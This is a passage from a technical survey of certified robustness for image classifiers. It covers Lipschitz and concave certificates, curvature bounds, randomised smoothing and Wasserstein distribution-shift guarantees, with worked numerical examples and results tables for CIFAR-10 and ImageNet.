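They also proved a lower bound of the same form, the average loss plus $l\,r$. Here $l$ is the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can gain on the correct label's score along a direction where the pattern of active units never changes again. Their adversary moves a tiny share of one example's probability very far in that direction. If the direction of steepest increase has this property, $l=\Lambda$ and the certificate is exact. The lower bound applies to first-order distance and unbounded inputs, so only the upper bound carries over to images with a limited pixel range.

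The computation required limits the formula to small networks. The eight hidden units in the paper's illustration have at most 256 activation patterns, but a thousand units could have up to $2^{1000}$. The paper's first version also stated a matching lower bound for smooth networks, which can't hold in general. If the last hidden layer uses tanh units, the scores are bounded, so the loss is bounded too and can't keep growing in proportion to the radius.

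### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

A certificate that depends on $\Lambda$ suggests training the model to keep $\Lambda$ small, by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+r\,\Lambda(\theta).$$

This is Lipschitz regularisation. The objective is always an upper bound on the worst average loss within radius $r$, and equals it for logistic regression with fixed labels. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of equality to general transport costs and much broader classes of model, under assumptions they describe as very mild. They used the result to give tight certificates for Lipschitz-regularised models and to relate adversarial training to distributional robustness.

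Equality can't hold for every loss at every radius. If the loss never exceeds 1, neither does the worst average, but $r\Lambda$ grows without limit as $r$ increases. Training on the regularised objective is still safe in that case because it minimises an upper bound, but it may penalise steepness that no adversary could exploit.

Cranko and colleagues applied the theory to kernel classifiers, which score a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training inputs. They developed new ways to enforce Lipschitz regularisation for these classifiers and tested them in experiments. Kernel classifiers avoid the problem of multiplying bounds across layers. With a Gaussian similarity of width $\sigma$, a standard argument bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score by $\|f\|/\sigma$, where $\|f\|$ is the norm that kernel methods already penalise in training. A deep network has no comparable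 shortcut, so the objective is only as good as the available bound on $\Lambda(\theta)$.

### An estimate from the gradients at the data

The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point anywhere in the input space, which may be far from all the data. Bai and colleagues use the slopes at the data points instead. For Wasserstein distance of order $p$ greater than 1, the worst average loss at radius $r$ is

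$$V(r)=V(0)+r\,\Upsilon+o(r),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;Z)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Here $o(r)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $r$ as $r$ shrinks. At order 2, $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square length of the gradient. For the pointwise adversary, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, so $\Upsilon$ is the average length.

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear around each example. Moving example $i$ by a small distance $t_i$ then raises its loss by up to $t_i$ times the length of its gradient. At order 2, which limits the average of $t_i^2$, making each $t_i$ proportional to the gradient's length raises the average loss most. The same calculation gives the directions and distances for the distributional attack of Bai and colleagues.

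For the loss $z^2$ with data points at 1 and 2, the slopes are 2 and 4, and $\Upsilon=\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. At radius 0.1 the estimate is 2.816 and the true value is 2.826. At radius 0.79 they are 5.0 and 5.625. At every radius $r$, the estimate is too low by exactly $r^2$ because it ignores the curvature of the loss. For a loss that flattens out away from the data, the estimate can be too high.

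Bai and colleagues assume that the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is weaker than the smoothness Sinha and colleagues need. The method is fast because it takes one gradient per example. They combined it with their conversion from loss to accuracy to estimate the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps under attack. For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, this took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds.

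They tested the estimates on dozens of public CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table shows how far the estimated share of clean accuracy kept under attack fell below the share the networks actually kept under their attacks. All perturbation budgets are in the maximum norm.

| Adversary | Budget | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2/255 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
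| Pointwise | 4/255 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Distributional, order 2 | 1/510 | 1.3 | 13.1 |
| Distributional, order 2 | 1/255 | 1.9 | 19.9 |

Under the pointwise attack at a budget of 4/255, the strongest network kept 91.0% of its clean accuracy, compared with an estimate of 88.7%. The estimates for the distributional adversary were much looser, even at budgets several times smaller.

In these tests every estimate was below the measured accuracy, as a lower bound should be. This is encouraging but proves little, because the measurements came from 50-step attacks and a stronger attack might push accuracy below the estimate. As noted earlier, some estimates fail at a pointwise budget of 8/255, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the worst-case cross-entropy growing faster than the straight line.

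One suggested rule of thumb for detecting this problem is to compare the one-step estimate of $V(r)$ with the loss that a five-step attack reaches, and to distrust the estimate if the two differ. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but an attack with extra steps still can't prove a bound. The method is therefore better suited to quick comparisons between networks at small budgets than to certification.

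### Growth rates and the concave certificate

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces the single slope with a curve that records how much the loss can rise within each distance. The growth rate of the loss around example $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i(t)=\sup\{\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta;z_i):d(z,z_i)\le t\}.$$

For an order $p$, Chu takes the largest growth rate over the data, $\Delta_{\max}(t)=\max_i\Delta_i(t)$, and plots it against $t^p$, the quantity whose average the adversary's budget limits. The next step is to find the curve's least concave majorant, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the original curve. Call this majorant $C$. The certificate is then

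$$V(r)\le V(0)+C(r^p).$$

The proof starts from the fact that moving any example by a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $C(t^p)$. The average rise under a transport plan is therefore at most the average of $C(t^p)$. Because $C$ is concave, this is at most $C$ evaluated at the average of $t^p$, and the budget limits that average of $t^p$ to at most $r^p$.

In the earlier example, a single image has its nearest misclassified neighbour at distance 1, and the loss counts errors. The growth rate is 0 below distance 1 and 1 at or beyond it. At order 2, the string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the squared distance goes from 0 to 1, so at radius 0.5 it gives the exact error rate of 25%. With only one data point, the certificate is exact for every loss.

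Chu's lower bound uses partial attacks. For each example, the adversary chooses a distance $t\ge r$ and moves a fraction $(r/t)^p$ of the example's probability that far, which uses exactly the permitted average. The best choice of $t$ for each example gives

$$V(r)\ge V(0)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{t\ge r}\Big(\frac rt\Big)^p\Delta_i(t).$$

With several data points, the two bounds can be far apart. In the earlier example, two of the ten images are 0.5 from an error and eight are 2 away. At radius 1 and order 2, the lower bound is 40%, the true worst error rate is 43.75% and the concave certificate is 100%. The certificate is so high because it applies the growth rate of the most vulnerable images to all ten. In a real dataset, a single unusually fragile image can therefore determine much of the certificate. The problem is less severe for smoother losses. For the loss $z^2$ with data points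 at 1 and 2, the bounds at radius 0.79 are 5.50 and 6.29, and the true value is 5.625.

The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz. The Lipschitz certificate is the special case in which a straight line replaces the majorant. A square-root loss is infinitely steep at zero and so has no Lipschitz constant, but changing its argument by $t$ raises it by at most $\sqrt t$. Chu also shows that, for any finite order, the two bounds are either finite at every positive radius or infinite at every positive radius.

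### Layer-wise scores

For a deep network, computing $\Delta_i(t)$ means finding the worst input within distance $t$, which is the search these certificates are meant to avoid. Chu therefore uses a looser curve called the adversarial score. For a layer, this is a concave, non-decreasing function $F$ such that inputs at most $t$ apart always have outputs at most $F(t)$ apart. If the first layer has score $F_1$ and the second has score $F_2$, the two together have score $F_2(F_1(t))$. The table gives some scores for Euclidean distance.

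| Layer | Adversarial score | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with weight matrix $W$ | $\lVert W\rVert t$ | $\lVert W\rVert t$ |
| ReLU | $t$ | $t$ |
| tanh, $n$ units | $2\sqrt n\tanh\big(t/(2\sqrt n)\big)$ | $t$ |
| Normalisation step of LayerNorm, $n$ numbers | $t/\sqrt{t^2/4n+c}$ | $t/\sqrt c$ |

LayerNorm, a common component of language models, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, using a small constant $c$ to prevent division by zero. With $n=768$ and $c=10^{-5}$, the score gives a maximum output change of 55 for an input change of 1, while the Lipschitz bound gives 316. The score is much lower because it uses the limit on the size of the outputs, which the Lipschitz constant does not reflect.

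For tanh units, the advantage over the Lipschitz bound shrinks as the layer widens. A change of 4 in the input becomes at most 1.93 after a single unit, 3.70 after a layer of 16 units, and 3.995 after a layer of 1,024 units, which is almost the Lipschitz bound of 4. In a wide layer, the adversary can spread the change across so many units that none saturates. ReLU units, linear layers and cross-entropy gain no advantage, so for an ordinary ReLU classifier the adversarial score equals the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and is just as loose.

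The score takes little more computation than the Lipschitz product and gives an upper bound at every order. Chu measured its tightness on a regression problem, in which a network with two layers of 16 tanh units learned to predict the travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points in the road network. At budgets up to 0.001, the score was always tighter than the Lipschitz certificate for this small network, while the gradient-based estimate could lie on either side of the true risk. Chu presents the results as curves without a table of values, and the comparison omits the exact worst-case loss, so it does not show how much slack remains in the score. A second experiment, on MNIST, concerns the gap between training and test accuracy and does not measure the certificate for images.

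### Provable bounds on curvature

The gradient-based estimate becomes a true upper bound if a proven smoothness constant $L$ is available. The loss can rise above its tangent plane by at most $\tfrac L2$ times the squared distance moved, so at order 2

$$V(r)\le V(0)+r\,\Upsilon+\tfrac L2r^2.$$

Computing this bound takes one gradient per example and no search. With exact surrogate losses and the best penalty above $L/2$, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is never higher than this bound, so the bound also limits how loose their method can be when $L$ is known.

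The next table applies the bounds to the input at $t=-4.6$ in the two-class model, where $L=0.25$.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst average loss, order 2 | 0.024 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Gradient and curvature bound | 0.046 | 0.53 | 3.18 |
| Lipschitz certificate | 0.51 | 2.01 | 5.01 |

The gradient estimate is far too low at the larger radii because the model is almost flat at this input. The curvature bound stays above the true value and is much closer to it than the Lipschitz certificate at small radii. But the curvature bound grows with the square of the radius, so the Lipschitz certificate becomes the tighter of the two at a radius of about 8. Chu's full concave certificate would match the first row because there is only one data point, but the layer-wise score for this loss gives the Lipschitz row.

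Proving a useful value of $L$ is difficult for a deep network. Two studies prove one for the network's scores. If the difference between any two labels' scores has curvature at most $\beta$, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_f$, the chain rule gives $L\le\beta+\tfrac12\Lambda_f^2$ for cross-entropy. A bound on $\beta$ therefore supplies the constant that WRM needs, although the Lipschitz term can still be large.

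*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a formula for the second derivatives of a network with differentiable activations and bounds their largest eigenvalues. The bound is differentiable, so training can include it as a penalty. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) passes a bound through the network one layer at a time, and this bound can also be penalised during training. Both methods give true upper bounds for smooth networks but do not cover ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly.

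Curvature bounds can also certify individual predictions without a Wasserstein ball. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, the gradient of this margin has length $g$, and its curvature is at most $\beta$. At distance $r$ the margin is at least $m-gr-\tfrac\beta2r^2$. With $m=1$, $g=2$ and $\beta=1$, this stays positive up to a radius of 0.449, so the correct label still scores higher than the runner-up within that distance. Entesari and colleagues also analyse attack certificates, which prove that an attack will succeed. Moving straight down the gradient leaves a margin of at most $m-gr+\tfrac\beta2r^2$, which reaches zero at 0.586. The nearest input where the two scores tie is therefore between 0.449 and 0.586 away, provided the move keeps pixels within their allowed range. With $\beta=10$, the certified radius falls to 0.29 and the same argument no longer proves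 that an attack exists.

The 2020 paper warns that networks trained without a curvature penalty, especially deep ones, can have large curvature bounds and therefore small certificates. Its experiments used networks of two, three and four layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. Training with the penalty gave higher certified accuracy than methods based on interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Entesari and colleagues, who describe their layer-by-layer method as scalable, extended the tests to CIFAR-10.

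## Certificates from added noise

Slope and curvature bounds come from a network's weights, and for a deep network they are useful only if training or design keeps them small. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common label. The certificate for this vote does not use the weights, so it applies to a network of any size or design. For this reason, smoothing has become the main way to certify large networks.

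### The majority vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard form of the guarantee. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an input $x$, and let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the noisy copy the label $c$. If $p>\tfrac12$, the majority vote returns $c$ for every input within a Euclidean distance of

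$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from $x$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p=0.9$ the inverse is about 1.28, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the certified radius is about 0.64.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. All we know about the region the network labels $c$ is that it contains a share $p$ of the original cloud, so the proof has to find the region of this kind that keeps the smallest share after the move. At a point $x'$, the density of the moved cloud is that of the original cloud multiplied by

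$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\delta,x'-x\rangle-\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $x'$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region therefore consists of the points farthest back in that direction, up to a total share of $p$. Its edge is a flat boundary at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of $x$. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre of the cloud by $\|\delta\|_2$, and the region still contains a share of

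$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than half of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the upper limit on $\|\delta\|_2$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 leaves the label with at least 68% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. It also shows that no larger radius can follow from $p$ alone, because the network might have that flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues also mention a more general result, that if $p(x)$ is the exact share of the vote, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore produces a score with a known Lipschitz constant, however steep the underlying network is.

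### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute the exact vote of a deep network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of those copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.63. The same 90% agreement among 1,000 copies gives a radius of about 0.55. Even a unanimous vote can't establish that $p=1$, so the radius it certifies is finite, about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000.

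Certifying one ImageNet photograph in this way took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

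The sampling also leaves a chance that a certificate is false, at most 0.1% per input in these experiments. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. The objection has some merit for a system that certifies millions of inputs, but the user sets the failure rate. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from about $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$.

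The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical Euclidean length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Networks trained on clean images classify such noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added. Accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs was still only 67% at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Later work puts a denoising model in front of the classifier, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes $\sigma$ as controlling a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

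Several recent methods reduce the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in one pass, then subtract a safety margin measured on separate images. Their method's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 inputs it has saved as much computation as the training required.

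*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) saves more computation by weakening the guarantee. Its test may wrongly approve some inputs, but on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs are both approved and misled by an attack. With this share set to 5% and a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the test approved 56% of images using 51 passes through the network, 50 of them to choose the label, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000 passes. The attacker is still a pointwise adversary with the same radius for every image, but the guarantee now covers a population of images instead of each one.

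### Smoothing the loss in the 2018 certificate

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues also makes a promise about a population, but its search requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, use noise to supply the smoothness. They average the loss over noisy copies:

$$\hat\ell(\theta;x)=\mathbb E_z[\ell(\theta;x+z)],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

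Averaging spreads each kink or jump in the loss over a width of about $\sigma$. Their Lemma 1 shows that if the original loss lies between 0 and $M$, the gradient of $\hat\ell$ changes by at most $2M/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance for any network.

Their main theorem has the same form as the 2018 certificate. If $P$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs, write $P_\sigma$ for their distribution after the noise. For any $\gamma>0$ and $\rho>0$,

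$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P_\sigma,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{s\sim P_\sigma}[\ell(\theta;s)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{x_0\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{x}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell(\theta;s)-\gamma\,c(s,x_0)\big]\Big].$$

The proof is the short half of the duality argument, with an average over the noise inside the search.

The training procedure, noisy adversarial learning, changes WRM in two places. At each ascent step, it draws $r$ noise vectors, adds each to the current image and averages the resulting gradients. After $K$ steps, it updates the weights using noisy copies of the final image. Yang and colleagues mostly use $K=r=4$, so the search takes 16 gradient calculations per image, about as many as WRM's 15. The network can still use ReLU units. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ReLU network had 64.7% accuracy at an attack radius of 1, compared with 54.7% for its ELU counterpart.

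The theorem counts the noise as part of the adversary's budget. With squared distance as the cost, the noise alone uses $d\sigma^2$ of the budget for an input of $d$ numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.1$, this is 30.7, a root-mean-square distance of 5.5. No noisy distribution is much closer than that to a finite set of images, so the theorem has nothing to bound at smaller budgets. The radii Yang and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, between 0.28 and 1.53, are too small to include the noise, although their formula for the radius includes it. They also prove that noise never raises the worst loss at a given budget, but this comparison favours the noisy classifier because the noise uses up part of the adversary's budget.

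The theorem is easy to repair by applying the budget only to the perturbation made before the noise. The bound then becomes Sinha and colleagues' certificate for the loss $\hat\ell$, and it follows from duality.

A larger difficulty is that the search is guaranteed to be concave only when the penalty is large. The second derivative of $\hat\ell$ in any direction is $\mathbb E[\ell\,(u^2-1)]/\sigma^2$, where $u$ is the noise in that direction divided by $\sigma$. It is largest when the loss is $M$ wherever $|u|>1$ and zero elsewhere, which gives $L\le0.48M/\sigma^2$, about a quarter of the constant in Lemma 1. Even so, a search at $\sigma=0.1$ and $M=1$ is guaranteed to be concave only for penalties above 24, and Yang and colleagues used penalties from 0.25 to 5. They also used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit $M$, so the bound does not apply to it.

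At a penalty high enough for this guarantee, the gradient of $\hat\ell$ is too small to move an image by more than about $0.82\sigma$, or 0.08 at this noise level. Noise therefore removes the need for smooth units, but $\sigma$ then limits how far the exact adversary can move an image, and more noise lowers accuracy. The loss can also be the plain error count, because the noise smooths out its jumps. The certificate then bounds the error rate of the noisy classifier directly, although estimating the gradients takes many more samples.

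The experiments mostly measured accuracy under projected-gradient attacks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an attack radius of 0.92, noisy adversarial learning kept 66.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for TRADES and 48.7% for SmoothAdv, which trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial images. Its clean accuracy, 85.4%, was also higher than theirs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, it kept 45.9% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for the next best method. On MNIST, all six methods scored between 97% and 98.3%. With ELU networks, noisy adversarial learning also beat WRM at every penalty tested.

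These gains may be overstated. The projected-gradient baseline looks too weak. It kept only 33.5% accuracy at a radius of 0.4, while a ResNet-18 in the study by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues kept 50.3% at 0.5 under the stronger AutoAttack. In another test by Yang and colleagues, with $K=8$ and $\sigma=0.12$, a network trained with one noise sample per step kept 73.7% accuracy at a radius of 1.75, while one trained with four kept 37.6%. Using one sample makes the search less exact, which should not make the network far more robust, so the noise may have weakened the attack.

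The advantage disappeared under Cohen and colleagues' certificate, which does not depend on any attack. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet at the main penalty, certified accuracy was about the same as, or slightly lower than, with a simpler method that trains networks to give stable outputs under noise.

### Accuracy over a shifted population

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) bounds accuracy directly, without a search. The classifier adds noise to an input once and returns the network's answer for the noisy input, without a vote. Its accuracy is the probability that this answer is right, averaged over the data and the noise.

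The bound uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. Two images at a distance $t$ produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies, and for normal noise the total variation between the clouds is

$$\psi(t)=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

A correct answer from the network is an event, so if the two images have the same label, its probability differs between them by at most $\psi(t)$.

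Now let the data shift by at most $\epsilon$ in first-order Wasserstein distance, with label changes forbidden. A transport plan pairs original inputs with shifted ones at an average distance of at most $\epsilon$. The accuracy changes by at most the average of $\psi(t)$ over these pairs. Because $\psi$ is concave, this average is at most $\psi$ of the average distance, the same step as in Chu's concave certificate. Hence

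$$|\text{accuracy after the shift}-\text{accuracy before}|\ \le\ \psi(\epsilon).$$

The result holds for any network. The noise gives every image a known density that overlaps with those of its neighbours. Without it, total variation between the original and altered test sets would be as useless as Hellinger distance was. The next table shows the largest possible loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

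| Average shift $\epsilon$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.3 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

Like the Lipschitz certificate, these limits also hold for an adversary with a squared-distance budget of $\rho=\epsilon^2$. For small shifts the accuracy loss is about $0.4\,\epsilon/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves it. But this loss is subtracted from the accuracy on noisy inputs, which falls as the noise grows.

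The certificate takes little computation because it covers only average accuracy. Estimating this with 100,000 noisy samples took about 25 seconds for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for a network of the same depth, or about 42 hours for the full test set. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the 100,000 samples must repeat images, and the stated 99.9% confidence applies only to that test set. Extending the guarantee to new images by Hoeffding's inequality would lower the estimated accuracy by less than two percentage points.

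Kumar and colleagues compared their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. The attack was designed for a budget on the average perturbation, so it skipped every image that would take a large change to misclassify. The certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy, though they show the values only as curves.

The bound holds in both directions, so it also applies to training data that someone has altered to make it useless for learning. A network trained on such "unlearnable" images can do well on other altered images but badly on clean ones. If each alteration has length at most 0.2 and the classifier adds noise with $\sigma=0.4$, its accuracy on clean images is within 20 percentage points of its accuracy on altered ones. In the experiments the two accuracies were similar, but the noise substantially reduced both.

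### Shifts in colour

The theorem also allows distances other than Euclidean, and Kumar and colleagues use one based on the settings of an image transformation. A colour shift with settings $(\theta_R,\theta_G,\theta_B)$ multiplies the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image to make its brightest value 1. For example, the settings $(1,-1,0)$ double the red and halve the green before rescaling. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector of settings that turns one into the other, or infinity if no colour shift does.

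The classifier applies a random colour shift with normally distributed settings before it runs the network. Two colour shifts in a row equal one shift with the sum of their settings, so shifting an image's colours only moves the centre of the noise, and the same formula for $\psi$ applies. A shift that doubles the red and halves the green has a length of 1.41. With $\sigma=10$, one of the noise levels used, applying it to every image lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 points. Measured in Euclidean distance, the same change would be far larger than any of the certificates described so far can cover.

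Noise of this size leaves the network little colour information, because it typically makes one colour channel hundreds of times stronger than the others relative to the original image. A limiting variant picks one channel at random, stretches it to full brightness and sets the others to zero. A colour shift can't affect the result, so $\psi$ is zero and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Rotating all hues by a random angle likewise gives 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. These guarantees are strong because the classifier discards the information that the shift would alter. This works for CIFAR-10 but would fail on tasks that depend on colour, such as telling a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

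For changes in brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform between 0 and $a$ in each setting, and distance is the sum of the changes in the two settings. A shift of size $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy by at most $\epsilon/a$, so with $a=12$, a shift of 1 lowers it by at most 8.3 percentage points. For small colour, hue and brightness shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an undefended network achieved. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the undefended network was tested only on random shifts and might do worse on adversarially chosen ones. None of these certificates covers a change outside the transformation, such as a colour shift combined with a slight blur.

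### One label, an average loss or an accuracy

The certificate of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the label of one input won't change within its radius. It doesn't guarantee that the label is right, which was Yang and colleagues' main objection. Yang and colleagues' certificate bounds an average loss, so, like the 2018 method, it relates to errors only indirectly unless the loss is the error count. Kumar and colleagues bound the accuracy itself but guarantee nothing about any single input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, address a different problem, using the Wasserstein distance between two single images, measured as the work of moving brightness across the picture.

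The choice between a vote and a single noisy answer also depends on the adversary. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and, for every image in a dataset, exactly 90% of noisy copies get the right label. The table gives the accuracy the theorems guarantee, ignoring sampling error.

| Distance | Vote, pointwise adversary | Vote, average budget | Single noisy answer, average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
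| 0.1 | 100% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 22% | 52% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The vote is always correct against a pointwise adversary that moves each image by up to 0.64, but it has no guarantee beyond that distance. An adversary with an average budget of 0.5 can move 78% of the images by 0.64 each and leave the rest alone, which may be enough to flip every vote it targets. The same moves only reduce the single noisy answer's chance of being correct on each targeted image from 90% to 50%, so its accuracy falls more gradually.

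## Guaranteed sizes compared with what people can see

A certificate at radius $r$ covers every perturbation of length $r$ or less, including those too faint to see. A certificate for an average budget likewise covers every smaller budget. The claim that certified robustness often holds only at sizes people can perceive is therefore false if taken literally.

A useful comparison covers both whether certified radii reach changes that people can see and how many images a network still classifies correctly at those radii. Training for a large radius lowers accuracy at small ones. *LipNeXt* describes two ImageNet networks, one trained for a Euclidean radius of 1 and the other for 36/255, or about 0.14. The first classifies only 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, so its certified accuracy at 0.14 can't exceed 41.0% and is probably well below that. The second has a certified accuracy of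 41.2% at 0.14 and classifies 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### From a radius to a change per pixel

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 255 steps between black and full brightness. If a perturbation has Euclidean length $r$ and the image consists of $n$ numbers, the root-mean-square change per number is

$$\frac{255\,r}{\sqrt n}\ \text{steps},$$

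however the perturbation is spread. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55.4, so a radius of 1 corresponds to 4.6 steps. ImageNet photographs are larger. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a denoising model for images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 196,608 numbers. The square root is about 443, and a radius of 1 corresponds to only 0.58 steps. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, another common size, the change per number is 14% larger.

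An image file stores values in whole steps, so it can't store a change of half a step. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change at most $255^2=65{,}025$ values by one step each, a third of those in the larger photograph. At a radius of 36/255, the limit is $36^2=1{,}296$ values, or 0.7%.

A Euclidean radius of 3 averages 1.7 steps per number on the larger photograph if the perturbation is spread across the whole image. Within the same radius, the attacker can instead concentrate the change and turn three pixels from black to white, which someone might notice in a dark area.

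A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number in an image by up to 8 steps at once. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover this attacker on CIFAR-10. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers maximum-norm changes of at most 1.95 steps.

### Certified accuracy at standard radii

Three methods account for most of the high certified accuracies in the next table. *LipNeXt* builds networks from layers that never increase distances. Most of these layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the network's Lipschitz constant more tightly than usual. To combine information from neighbouring positions, it shifts some features sideways or up and down instead of using convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution preserves distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change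 of sign. The largest of these networks has two billion parameters.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* uses randomised smoothing with a denoiser. The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The method therefore searches for noise that makes the denoised images as hard as possible for the classifier to label correctly, and trains the classifier on these images.

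In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine two training goals for the maximum norm. The first is to make the network's outputs on attacked images resemble those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on the unaltered images. The second is to lower an upper bound on the loss, where the bound is computed by interval bound propagation. After training, a separate verifier tries to prove that each prediction is robust. The paper also lists results for SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

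The radii are Euclidean unless marked $\ell_\infty$, and the ImageNet conversions assume 256 by 256 pixels.

| Dataset | Radius | Change per number (steps) | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | up to 2 | Distillation | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | up to 8 | Distillation | 53.7% | 35.8% |
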